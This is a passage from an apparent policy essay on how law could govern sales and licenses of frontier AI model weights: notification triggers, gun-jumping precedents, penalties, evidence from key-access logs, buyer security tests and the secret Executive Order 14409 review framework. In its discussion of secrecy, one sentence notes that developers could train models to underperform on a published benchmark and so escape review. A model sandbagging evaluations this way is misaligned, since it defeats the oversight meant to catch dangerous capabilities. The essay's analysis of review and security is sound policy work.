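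The drug rule is a useful precedent for the procedure but not for the wording. A developer that licenses a copy of its weights and continues to sell access to the model has kept a commercially significant right, so the license would not count as an acquisition under the drug rule. The rule's legal support has also weakened. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2015, partly out of deference to the FTC's reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. Even with a new definition of an asset, a deal would still have to exceed the HSR Act's price threshold, and the agencies could consider only competition. Congress would do better to write the definition into a separate law on AI models.

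Such a law could state that a person acquires a notifiable asset when they can first read a complete set of a listed model's weights, regardless of what the contract calls the arrangement or who else keeps a copy. "Complete" needs a careful definition, because a seller could otherwise avoid filing by leaving out one of a model's hundred layers and letting the buyer retrain it, or by rounding the weights so that the files are no longer identical. The definition should include any set of weights from which the recipient could recover most of the model's performance with a small share of the original training compute, perhaps 1%.

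An ordinary commercial license could easily meet this definition. Suppose a hospital group pays $3 million a year to run a frontier model on its own machines, to keep patient records in the building. The group is not a competitor and has no plans to misuse the model, but if its technicians can read the weights, a thief who breaks into its network can copy them. Requiring notice of this license would be reasonable, but a long review would be a mistake. The short form and a wait of a few days would be enough for most such customers.

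The developer could also supply the model in a sealed machine that decrypts the weights only inside the chips, and keep the ability to revoke the keys. If the seal works, the hospital cannot read or copy the weights, and no filing is necessary. The rule would then give developers a commercial reason to offer the safer arrangement, and a reviewer would need to test only the machine's design instead of vetting every customer.

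### Adding up staged licenses

A buyer could try to keep a deal outside the definition of a transfer of control by splitting it into contracts that would not provide a usable model on their own. One contract might deliver half of the model's layers in January, ostensibly for research, and another the rest in June. Or one subsidiary could receive the encrypted weights while another receives the keys.

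The HSR rules already add together assets that a buyer acquires from the same seller within 180 days. This doesn't catch a series of nonexclusive licenses, because the rules don't count them as assets. A model law could instead combine everything that a recipient and its affiliates have obtained from a developer, and require notice before the delivery that completes the set. Deliveries would be combined no matter how far apart they were, so the parties could not avoid a filing by waiting 181 days. The record of deliveries would be manageable if it covered only weights, keys and the code needed to run the model.

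The main risk for ordinary customers is repeated filing. A hospital may receive an improved version of its model every month, and each version is technically a new set of weights. Under a strict rule, the hospital would have to file 12 times a year for the same model on the same machines. One notice could cover all updates for two years, provided the location, the security and the customer's rights stayed the same. It should not cover a new model that the official has listed separately. Otherwise, a company that had cleared a modest model in 2027 could receive a far more dangerous one in 2028 without filing again, particularly if it had a long license to future models, as Microsoft does.

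### Treating a license and key staff as one deal

The CCIA objects to any rule that depends on whether employees form the "core" of a business, because companies could not tell in advance whether they had to file. A numerical test would be clearer, but the number and comparison group are hard to choose. Google hired about 23% of Character.AI's employees, including the founders and people who trained its models. A rule that required notice when a buyer hired a quarter of a startup's staff would have missed that deal. A better test would count only people who had worked on training the model or had access to its weights and training code.

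Even then, an ordinary customer could meet the test by accident. Large technology companies routinely license one another's models and hire one another's engineers. If a bank licenses a model from a 12-person developer and later hires three of its engineers through a job advertisement, it has hired a quarter of the team without planning a takeover. The rule should therefore also require some agreement between the companies about the staff, such as a release from their contracts, a payment for losing them or a promise not to sue. This condition would cover Microsoft's $30 million payment to Inflection but not the bank's hiring.

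This information could come from the companies' contracts, which they already have at signing. The problem is old. A letter in the FTC's files refers to earlier guidance on whether payments to a seller for persuading its employees to join the buyer should count toward the price.

A waiting period should delay only the license and the training code. Making engineers wait for government permission to change jobs would seriously restrict people who have done nothing wrong. In California, where many developers are based, employers generally can't enforce a ban on joining a competitor anyway. The reviewer would have to accept that the engineers may start their new jobs, and bring what they know, before it decides.

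The table shows what each of the three clauses would add.

| Arrangement | Full copy counts as an asset | Staged licenses count together | License and key staff count as one deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| License (c), with a full copy and 60 staff | Notify | Adds nothing | Adds the staff to the same filing |
| The same license, delivered in two halves | Missed | Notify before the second half | Notify, if the companies agreed on the hiring |
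| Training software and most of the team, but no weights | Missed | Missed | Notify |
| Hospital with a readable copy on its own machines | Short form | One notice covers routine updates | Not covered |
| Hospital with a sealed machine | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bank with online access that hires three engineers by advertisement | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The first clause would cover most transfers of weights, and the second mainly keeps parties from avoiding the first. The third is harder to justify as a separate trigger, because a buyer that gets no weights gains no power over an existing model. It would extend the law from control over models to the ability to build them. A legislature that does not want to go so far could consider the transfer of staff only when deciding how closely to examine a deal that already requires notice. In (c), for example,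 the parties would have to file a full form instead of a short one because of the 60 engineers.

Lawyers will eventually find an arrangement that none of the clauses covers, so the law also needs an avoidance rule. The rule should depend on whether the recipient ends up with substantially the same powers over the model as a covered transfer would give it, because a test of purpose would miss parties who had another reason for their structure. The CCIA's complaint about vague standards would be fair if companies faced daily fines for misjudging such a test. The legislature could therefore limit fines to transfers that meet the fixed definitions or that the parties deliberately disguised. For any other arrangement with the same effect, the reviewer would have only the power to call it in for review, and companies that wanted certainty could ask for a ruling before delivering the weights.

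## Acting before clearance and how it is punished

A company that has filed or asked for a ruling must wait for the answer, which is hard when its product loses value every month. Some companies avoid the wait by never filing, and others file but close the deal before the waiting period ends. A less obvious breach, which companies can commit unintentionally, is to file and close on time but let the buyer start running the seller's business before closing.

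### Taking control before closing

Under the HSR Act, a buyer may not gain "beneficial ownership" of a business before the waiting period ends, even if no shares have been transferred. Officials consider who profits if the business gains value, who bears the loss if it fails and who controls its operations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The department wrote the statement for a case against three oil producers that had filed and closed their deal only after clearance.

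XCL Resources and Verdun Oil agreed in July 2021 to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. According to the government's complaint, the contract gave the buyers the right to approve EP's drilling plans and many of its ordinary expenses from the day of signing. XCL immediately stopped EP from drilling new wells. EP ran short of oil that autumn, and the contract made the buyers bear the cost. Verdun also told EP to raise prices in some customer contracts, and EP did. The companies amended the agreement after 94 days to give EP back its independence.

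In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay $5,684,377, a record for this kind of breach. Gibson Dunn (2025) reports that EP, the seller, paid about half, so a seller that lets a buyer take over early can be punished too. A few months earlier, Legends Hospitality had settled similar allegations for $3.5 million.

The European Commission's best-known case of this kind concerns Altice, a cable and telecoms group that bought the operator PT Portugal in 2015. The contract gave Altice vetoes over PT Portugal's ordinary business. According to JD Supra, Altice sometimes used its influence even before it notified the deal, and it received sensitive information about PT Portugal. In 2018 the Commission fined Altice €124.5 million, half for failing to notify in time and half for breaching the standstill duty.

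The EU courts upheld both findings but reduced the fine for failing to notify. The General Court cut it by €6.22 million because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before and just after signing, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2023). The Court of Justice cut it by another €3.1 million in November 2023, according to White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A* (2023), leaving Altice to pay about €115 million in total.

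A pending case may extend the duty to informal influence. The Commission cleared the media group Vivendi's purchase of the publisher Lagardère in June 2023, but it suspects that Vivendi influenced Lagardère's decisions before then. *Vivendi gets fresh EU charges in Lagardère gun-jumping probe* (Comte, Hirst and Boyce, 2026) reports that the Commission sent charges in July 2025 and added "new significant evidence" in July 2026. Clifford Chance (2026) infers from the case that the Commission has no fixed list of decisions that show control. In a media company, such decisions can include editorial choices, program schedules and hiring. At an AI developer, they would presumably include what to train, when to release it and who works on safety.

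In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the EU standstill duty covers only steps that contribute to a change of control. It therefore found no breach by KPMG's Danish firm, which had given notice to leave the international KPMG network before the authorities approved its merger with Ernst & Young. This limit would matter for model weights, because a buyer can receive a complete copy without gaining any control over the company that made it.

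### Failing to file and closing early

The largest American penalty for failing to file came in July 2026, against Edwards Lifesciences, a heart valve maker. Two years earlier, Edwards had bought JC Medical, a smaller device maker, from Genesis MedTech. According to the FTC, Edwards paid $115 million, just below the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time, plus later milestone payments. It also invested $25 million in Genesis, which the FTC treated as part of the price. A day after closing, Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only competitor, but a court blocked that deal in January 2026.

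Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The $12 million total exceeds the previous record of $11 million, set in 2016, according to Weil. The National Law Review calculates that Edwards paid only about 25% of the maximum daily penalty, and Genesis about 5%. Companies usually pay nothing for a first honest mistake. Chambers describes an informal "one free pass" for those that report the error themselves, submit the overdue filing and explain what went wrong.

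Illumina, by contrast, closed its deal openly before clearance. The gene-sequencing company wanted to buy Grail, which develops blood tests for cancer. The Commission opened an in-depth review in July 2021, and on 18 August Illumina announced that it had completed the purchase anyway. The Commission later accused Illumina of weighing the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe Grail if the deal failed, according to MedTech Dive. That fee was $300 million, according to JD Supra.

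The Commission took 72 days to order Illumina to keep Grail separate and stop most sharing of confidential information. It prohibited the deal in September 2022, and in July 2023 it fined Illumina about €432 million and Grail a symbolic €1,000. Illumina spun Grail off in June 2024. Ten weeks later the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction, and within three days the Commission withdrew the fines and all its other decisions in the case, according to the European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024).

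Illumina therefore paid neither the fee nor the fine, but it still lost Grail, partly because the FTC had also ordered a sale. A standstill duty binds a buyer only if the authority has jurisdiction, and a buyer with a plausible legal objection may decide to close the deal and litigate afterwards. If Illumina had been buying model weights, it could have copied them on the first of those 72 days and kept the copy through three years of litigation.

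CFIUS, by contrast, imposes no general standstill duty. Once 30 days have passed since a mandatory filing, the parties may usually close at their own risk, unless CFIUS suspends the deal. Since December 2024, the maximum penalty for skipping a mandatory filing has been $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

The largest CFIUS penalty made public by the end of 2024 was the $60 million T-Mobile paid for its conduct after merging with Sprint. It had violated a mitigation agreement by failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and failing to report that access promptly. This case is closer to a leak of model weights than any of the merger cases, because the penalty concerned who could access the data.

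### What the parties may do while they wait

Before closing, a buyer needs to find out what it is buying, and both sides need to plan how they will combine. The law allows this, and it also allows contract terms that stop the seller from wasting its assets. The U.S. Department of Justice accepts customary terms of this kind but objects when the seller needs the buyer's consent for everyday decisions. In the department's 2002 case against the software company Computer Associates, the seller needed the buyer's approval to offer customers discounts of more than 20%.

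Sharing information is a separate problem, particularly between competitors, because each company may know the other's prices and plans if the deal fails. Companies use a "clean team," a small group that may see sensitive data but takes no part in pricing, strategy or competitive planning. The team passes on only summaries that lawyers have checked. The XCL settlement requires the oil companies to use clean-team agreements in future deals with competitors, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025).

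In 2018 guidance, FTC staff advise sellers to share as little as possible, stop people from downloading or e-mailing files, and check that bidders destroy what they received. They also suggest that bidders destroy their own analysis of the data. Most of this would suit AI models well, but a clean team is the wrong protection for the weights. Limiting access to people who can be trusted not to set prices does not stop a thief from breaking into the laptop or server where they keep the files.

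The buyer can learn most of what it needs without receiving the model's files. It can test the model on the developer's servers, with a cap on the number of questions so that it cannot collect enough answers for distillation. A neutral laboratory can inspect the weights and training records and report on them. The buyer can also ask for a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the files. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the buyer can compute it again at closing to check that it received the model it tested.

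Clean-team members will still pick up some technical knowledge that no one can destroy afterward. The best substitute for destroying it would be to choose members who don't train the buyer's own models and to keep them off that work for some months if the deal fails.

### Four ways to jump the gun with a model

Suppose a company with its own AI business has agreed to buy the developer in (a) for $20 billion and is waiting for clearance.

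A buyer that receives a model's weights for due diligence before clearance would probably not breach the HSR Act by that alone. The buyer gets information but does not yet run the business or bear its losses, and FTC staff note that gun-jumping typically also involves coordinating business activities. If the companies compete, the exchange might break the separate ban on anticompetitive agreements. The FRONTIER Act bill, in the version the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, would not restrict this step much either. Under the bill, giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer would not even have to publish a report. A standstill duty for models would cover this step if it treated first access to readable weights as the closing, whatever the purpose of the access.

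**The two companies run a joint training job.** Competitors sometimes collaborate lawfully, and an arm's-length research contract signed before the deal could continue. The job would look more like early control if the buyer chose what to train or agreed to cover the developer's losses, as XCL and Verdun did with EP's shortages. If the job starts from the developer's weights and runs on chips whose memory the buyer can read, the buyer has the weights. If both companies contribute data, the job produces a single set of weights that no one can divide if the reviewer blocks the deal.

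**Safety staff move early.** Employees may resign and work for anyone, including the buyer. The buyer would commit a breach if it gave orders to people who still work for the developer, for example by reassigning the developer's safety team to its own models. The developer's model would then have less protection while officials were deciding whether the buyer could be trusted with it. Staff who change employers should lose their access to the developer's systems the same day, since the buyer could get the weights through an old account.

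**The buyer sets a release date.** This is the clearest breach of the four, and is much like XCL stopping EP's drilling. The contract could forbid the developer to publish its weights before closing, because publication would destroy much of what the buyer is paying for, but it could not give the buyer a veto over ordinary product launches. If the buyer's engineers find a dangerous flaw during their tests, they can tell the developer, but the developer has to decide whether to postpone the release.

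| Act before clearance | HSR standstill duty today | Standstill duty written for models | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer tests the model on the developer's servers | No breach | No breach | Records of questions and answers |
| Buyer gets readable weights for due diligence | Probably no breach by itself | Breach | Logs of file access and key use |
| Joint training job on the buyer's chips | Breach if the buyer directs the work or takes on its risks | Breach if the buyer can read the weights or directs the work | Job records, saved copies, computing bills |
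| Developer's safety staff take orders from the buyer | Likely breach | Likely breach | Messages, reporting lines, account permissions |
| Buyer sets the release date | Breach | Breach | Messages, approval forms, changed launch plans |

### Finding the evidence

In the cases so far, the authorities relied mostly on contracts, internal messages and testimony. These will remain the best evidence of who set a release date. EU law gives the Commission broad powers to demand them. According to Paul Weiss (2026), the General Court dismissed challenges by Vivendi and Lagardère to two of these demands in June 2026 and confirmed that such demands can cover personal information and journalists' sources where justified.

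Copying model weights leaves technical traces. Developers can encrypt the weights, and the system that issues the decryption keys can record each use. That log is much shorter than a record of all network traffic and easier for an official to check. A transfer of two terabytes to an outside address would also show up in the cloud provider's records. The parties could alter their own logs if both wanted to hide a transfer, so a standstill rule should require the cloud provider or another outsider to keep a copy of the logs until the review ends.

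Officials can use computing records to find training jobs that the buyer cannot explain. If they suspect that the buyer fine-tuned a copy of the model, they can compare its weights with the original's, because fine-tuning normally changes them only slightly. This comparison does not detect distillation, because a distilled model's weights do not resemble the original's. The records would also miss a copy that an employee carried out on a drive and the buyer ran on undisclosed machines, so a lack of suspicious entries is only weak evidence that no transfer took place.

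### What the fines amount to

The HSR Act allows a maximum penalty of $53,088 for each day of a breach. This figure normally rises with inflation every January, but the White House budget director canceled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had left officials without price data for October 2025 (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026). Chambers gives $54,540, but Business Law Today's *A Cautionary Tale* (2026), which appeared after the Edwards settlement, confirms the lower figure.

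The table applies each penalty to the $20 billion purchase, completed 100 days too early. The New York law and the FRONTIER Act bill punish a missing disclosure statement and have no waiting period, so the table applies their penalties to a developer that leaves its statement out of date for 100 days. For fines based on turnover, the example buyer has worldwide turnover of $100 billion.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | For this deal | Share of the price |
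|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1428 (New York) | $1,000 a day | $100,000 | 0.0005% |
| FRONTIER Act bill, registration | $10,000 a day | $1 million | 0.005% |
| HSR Act, each company | $53,088 a day | $5.3 million | 0.027% |
| FRONTIER Act bill, general penalty | $1 million a day | $100 million | 0.5% |
| National Security and Investment Act (UK) | 5% of turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher | $5 billion | 25% |
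| EU Merger Regulation | 10% of turnover | $10 billion | 50% |
| CFIUS, missed mandatory filing | $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher | $20 billion | 100% |

The general penalty in the FRONTIER Act bill applies to any breach of its section 4, which includes the registration duty, but a court would probably still apply the specific $10,000 penalty to a late statement. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the New York penalty is added to any others in the same article. Some states also fine companies that skip a state merger filing. Business Law Today gives maximums of $10,000 a day in Washington and Colorado and, from January 2027, $25,000 a day in California. A company that filed nowhere and owed the maximum in all three states and under the HSR Act would pay about $9.8 million for 100 days, which is only 0.05% of the price.

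A company that cares only about money will break the rule if

G > p × F,

where G is the gain from closing early, F is the fine, and p is the chance that the authorities discover the breach and collect. Suppose that closing 100 days sooner is worth 1% of the price, or $200 million, and that p is one-half. The fine would have to be at least $400 million, or $4 million a day, to remove the incentive. That is about 75 times the HSR maximum for one company.

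The incentive to act before clearance is stronger for a license to a model that quickly becomes outdated. If the $2 billion license in (c) loses half its value every six months, as assumed earlier, the buyer would lose about $630 million by waiting 100 days. Under a law that copied the HSR rate, the fines for those 100 days would be less than 1% of that loss.

A flat daily fine takes a larger share of the purchase price when the deal is small or the breach is long. The XCL penalty was about 0.4% of the purchase price, whereas the Edwards and Genesis penalties together came to almost 9% of the $140 million that Edwards paid up front. A legislature could set the daily maximum at a flat sum or a share of the deal's value, whichever is higher. At 0.05% a day, the buyer in the $20 billion deal would owe up to $1 billion after 100 days. For the $90 million bankruptcy sale in (b), 0.05% is only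 $45,000 a day, so the flat sum would have to be large enough to deter the parties on its own.

Fines based on turnover are large enough to worry a big technology company, even though authorities rarely impose the maximum. Altice's fine was roughly 1% of its revenue, according to Law360's *EU Illumina Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach*. At that rate the buyer in the table would pay $1 billion. But for a well-funded startup with no sales, a percentage of turnover would be zero. The UK's £10 million alternative partly solves this problem. British law also makes completing a notifiable acquisition without approval a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, which executives have reason to fear even at a small company.

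### Voiding a deal after the weights have moved

A void deal has no legal effect. If the parties to (c) went ahead without a required approval, the buyer would have no valid license. It could not enforce the developer's promises of updates and technical help, and the developer could sue it for using the model. The buyer would also struggle to prove its right to use the model if it later wanted to borrow money, sell itself or offer the model to cautious corporate customers. These problems would be serious for an established company but would hardly affect a buyer that runs the model in secret.

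Voiding the license could even make things worse, because it probably contains the buyer's promises to guard the files, keep them in certain places and not resell them, and those promises would be voided too. A model law should therefore keep the buyer's security duties in force and add a duty to delete the weights and anything trained from them, though officials would still have to find the copies. The FTC ordered something similar in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models built from customers' pictures.

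The threat of voiding a transfer probably does more good as a deterrent to the seller than as a remedy after the weights have moved. A developer that delivered the weights early might have to repay $2 billion while the buyer kept a working copy. The developer therefore has a reason to wait for clearance, and only it can release the files. The threat is weaker if the developer is nearly bankrupt and will have spent the money before anyone asks for it back.

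### Reputation and repeated dealings

Open defiance is very rare. JD Supra described Illumina's as the first and only case in which companies deliberately completed a deal during a Commission review. Fines don't explain this well in the United States, where the maximum is trivial compared with the price of a large deal. A better explanation is that large companies expect to deal with the same officials again. They will want approval for the next purchase, and their lawyers will be back with other clients. The FTC's informal free pass rewards a company for being honest about its first mistake, and Edwards now has to give the FTC advance notice of certain purchases for five years.

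Large AI developers have more at stake than most companies because they sell to governments, need permits for data centers and depend on export officials, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. These authorities would probably have little patience with a developer that had just handed its weights to an unapproved buyer. This is a powerful deterrent, but relying on it is uncomfortable because officials could put the same pressure on a company that had broken no rule.

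The argument also fits the cases poorly. Edwards must have known that the FTC would examine its purchase of JC Medical's competitor, which it announced a day after the JC Medical deal. Yet, on the government's account, it still arranged the JC Medical deal to avoid a filing. Illumina expected years of dealings with the Commission. For both companies, the gains from speed outweighed whatever goodwill they expected to lose. The government can also sue to stop or undo a merger, so some of the compliance that looks like concern for reputation may be fear of losing the business.

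Reputation matters least to the parties most likely to worry a reviewer. A developer that is closing down has no future deals to protect, and a company set up to buy one model may never file again. For a bankruptcy sale like (b), making early delivery difficult would be safer than threatening a fine that nobody will be left to pay. The bankruptcy court, which already has to approve the sale, could order a neutral custodian to hold the encrypted weights and the only keys, and to release them to the buyer after the waiting period.

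## What the reviewer would decide and what conditions it could set

A custodian can keep the weights locked until the waiting period ends, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the buyer should get them. Merger officials would look for harm to competition, and foreign investment officials would look for risks to national security. A law on model transfers could add a third test of whether the new holder can meet the previous holder's safety and security duties.

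### Three tests and their evidence

To apply the competition test, officials would mainly need to know how many customers choose between the buyer's models and the seller's, and whether the buyer also sells something rival developers depend on, such as chips or cloud computing. Most of this evidence is in the companies' sales records and internal messages.

The national security test that CFIUS applies combines threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a frontier model, a reviewer would need intelligence on the buyer and its owners to judge the threat, an account of who could access the weights after the deal to judge the vulnerability, and tests of the model's most dangerous abilities to judge the consequence. Only the intelligence on the buyer depends heavily on secret sources.

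The third test, a successor test, would resemble the rule for buyers of nuclear plants, who must show that they have the skills and money to run them. The buyer of a model would submit a security plan, a budget, the names and experience of the people in charge, and the safety framework it intends to follow. Since the buyer holds nearly all of this evidence, it should have to prove that it qualifies, whereas in an American merger case the government has to prove the harm.

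A successor test that only compared the buyer with the seller would be too easy to pass when the seller was careless. Under New York's law, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue also has few duties to pass on. The law should therefore attach fixed duties to the model itself. But if those duties are very demanding, only the seller's largest rivals may be able to meet them. Every bidder for a bankrupt developer might then fail either the successor test or the competition test.

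### One developer, three buyers

Suppose the developer in (a) lets 30 named employees read the weights, keeps the decryption keys in special hardware and employs 50 security staff. An American software company with no AI models of its own offers to buy the developer for $20 billion. The buyer plans to move the weights to its general cloud account, where 600 administrators could read them, and to dismiss half of the security staff.

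A competition reviewer would clear the deal because the two businesses don't overlap, and CFIUS could not review a domestic buyer. If the national security test covered domestic buyers, the result would depend on whose intentions the reviewer considered. The software company means no harm, so a reviewer who considered only the buyer would find hardly any threat, however exposed the weights were. The reviewer would find a serious risk after also considering the foreign intelligence services that might steal the weights. The company would fail the successor test because it can't protect the model as the developer did.

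The risk of a leak grows almost in proportion to the number of people with access, as long as each person's chance of leaking the weights is small. Nobody knows the real chance, but if it were 1 in 10,000 per year, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 0.3% with 30 people and about 6% with 600.

Other buyers would get different answers for the same developer:

| Buyer | Harm to competition | National security | Successor test |
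|---|---|---|---|
| American software company with weak security | Pass | Pass if only the buyer's intentions count; otherwise doubtful | Fail, unless it improves its security |
| Rival American frontier developer with strong security | Likely fail | Pass | Pass |
| Company that a hostile state owns, with strong security and no AI products | Pass | Fail | Pass on paper |

The software company can fix its weaknesses with money and time, so blocking the deal would be excessive. A reviewer could instead approve the purchase with conditions.

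### Conditions and how to check them

Dechert thinks CFIUS may use more targeted, concrete conditions and fewer broad, open-ended agreements, because the Trump administration wants mitigation to be simpler. Targeted conditions would suit work that a buyer can finish before delivery, such as installing hardware for the keys. But model weights need protection for as long as they are worth stealing, so a reviewer would also need some conditions that last.

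The most obvious condition is a security standard. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, ranging from defenses that stop amateurs to ones that could withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The third level is meant to withstand criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A reviewer could require the software company to reach a stated level before it receives the keys. To check, the reviewer could hire specialists to try to steal a dummy file from the systems that will hold the weights. If they succeed, the company needs to improve its security. If they fail, that is weaker evidence that the weights would be safe, because a hostile state would have more time and better tools.

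Requiring a buyer to keep the safety staff is harder, because employees can resign. The buyer can promise to keep a set number of posts filled and to report departures, and the reviewer can check those promises against payroll records. But a company can employ 50 safety specialists and ignore them, so the reviewer could also pick a few recent releases and ask for the test results, the specialists' written advice and the final decision. If the advice never changed a decision, the staff probably have little influence. The published safety framework is simpler to monitor, since anyone can see whether the new owner has weakened the text.

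A limit on copies needs a register of where each permitted copy is and who can decrypt it. The developer can also mark each copy with its own tiny, harmless changes to the weights, which would help investigators trace a leaked file to its holder. A thief who suspects this may be able to weaken the mark with further training. The register and the decryption-key logs cover only the copies the buyer declares. A ban on resale is easier to enforce against a company that advertises the model than against one that quietly sells the files to a single customer.

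An auditor could carry out all of these checks, but its reliability would depend largely on who chooses and pays it. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that private verifiers could become rubber stamps because the laboratories they audit would pay them. In EU merger cases, the companies pay for a monitoring trustee, but the European Commission has to approve their choice. A reviewer of model transfers could go further and choose the auditor, then repeat a sample of the checks itself. Annual visits would be too rare because the model may be out of date by the second one.

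The government can also take rights inside the company. In June 2025 President Trump allowed Nippon Steel of Japan to buy U.S. Steel on conditions that included a perpetual "golden share." According to Dechert, the share gives the government consent rights over specified matters. For example, U.S. Steel needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or shift production abroad. For an AI developer, the matters requiring consent could include publishing the weights, storing them abroad and selling a copy. Officials could fairly easily check compliance on decisions that the board has to make, because minutes and contracts would record them, but a golden share would not stop an engineer from copying the weights.

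Officials can also use consent rights for purposes that have little to do with the original review. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the Commerce Secretary threatened to use the golden share. The dispute was mainly about jobs. An official with similar rights over an AI developer could demand changes to how its model answers political questions in return for consent to something else. Consent rights over a model should therefore be few and should expire when the model is no longer at the frontier.

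Vague conditions are difficult to check. When Commerce lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had promised to look for security risks itself, tell officials about malicious use and work with them on later models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An auditor could look for incidents that Anthropic had failed to report, but could not tell whether the company had worked with officials enough without knowing what they expected.

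### Executive Order 14409

American officials already review some frontier models before release, under an order that gives them a lot of discretion. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several departments to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners," whom officials help select.

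Participation is voluntary, and section 5(c) gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

Neither the benchmark nor the framework for the reviews is public. The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House did not plan to release the framework and would give the details only to companies in the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September.

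Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. The framework appears to exclude models with public weights. A person familiar with a White House briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk." During the review, high-security facilities are supposed to hold the model and log access in detail.

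Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. Later that month the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it withheld another 30 records in full, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

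The government did have to provide an index of the records it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes. The framework is seven pages long. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, officials told AI laboratories which trusted partners they had cleared for early access to a model. The names came from confidential customer lists. Officials are therefore already deciding which of a developer's customers may use a model first, by criteria that outsiders can't see.

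The order would be little help with transfers. The 30 days come before a model's first release, but the developer might sell the model or go bankrupt a year later. The benchmark measures the model's cyber abilities, and the order does not mention testing how well a buyer could protect the weights.

### The charge of licensing without rules

Critics on the left and right argue that the program works like a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* relies mainly on two events. Ten days after the order, Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not get approval for a broad launch until July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the same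 events and calls the program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime."

OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and HSF Kramer advises that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer not to take part. Just Security argues that the President would have needed statutory authority to make licensing mandatory. If that is right, officials may have used pressure to get something they had no authority to order. However, the public evidence for this comes from two companies in one month, and secrecy makes it hard to tell how often officials have made similar requests since.

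Without published rules, outsiders also can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Anthropic's Fable 5 but faced no comparable order. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical case in which officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, for early access to a model before an election. Nothing suggests this has happened, and the think tank also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Closer White House involvement could increase such worries. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center were informally answering to a White House office.

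On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration to ask for a law (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They accept that the government may have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models, but they mainly argue that if customers and allies can lose access to an American model without warning, some will choose Chinese models that look more predictable. They asked how officials distinguish an isolated way around a model's safeguards from an ability that makes the model too dangerous. They also asked what chance a company gets to see the case against it, offer technical evidence and appeal.

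More than two dozen organizations from the left and right made a narrower request in September, asking the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

### The security case for secrecy

According to Bot Mutiny, the government told Protect Democracy it was withholding the records because disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security." The government also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of companies' business information and the privacy of advice to the President.

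There are good reasons for some secrecy. If the NSA published the tasks in its benchmark, developers could train models to do badly on them and escape review, and hostile governments would learn which attacks American officials fear most. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to work out which banks and utilities were still waiting for the best defensive tools. In a transfer case, publishing the evidence about a buyer could expose an informant.

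These reasons for secrecy are much weaker for the basic rules. A foreign spy would gain little from knowing that a review lasts 30 days, who makes the decision and what a company has to prove. CFIUS keeps its evidence secret, but its procedures and the factors it considers are public. The seven-page framework may mix harmless rules with sensitive details, in which case officials could publish the rules and put the rest in a classified annex. The senators asked for answers to their questions in that form.

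### What a transfer review would need

A transfer reviewer could block a $20 billion sale or force a bankrupt developer to find another buyer. Congress would have to grant that power by statute, which should require a published test, written reasons, a deadline and a right to appeal.

The test could let the reviewer block a transfer or set conditions only if the recipient can't meet the fixed security and safety duties for the model, or if there is credible evidence that the recipient would use the model to cause serious harm or give it to someone who would. Existing agencies could continue to handle harm to competition. A general public interest test, like the one for broadcast licenses, would invite the political bargaining that has worried critics of the present system.

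Written reasons would show whether officials had applied the test. A short public version could leave out trade secrets, as the European Commission's published merger decisions do. The parties would get a fuller version, and a judge could see the classified evidence. Every condition should be in writing too. The senators asked under what authority officials informally demand changes to a model and how officials record those demands, which suggests the senators suspect some go unrecorded.

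The deadline needs a default outcome in case the reviewer does nothing. Approval by default, as under the HSR Act, is risky when the office is overworked, but refusal by default lets officials block a deal without giving a reason.

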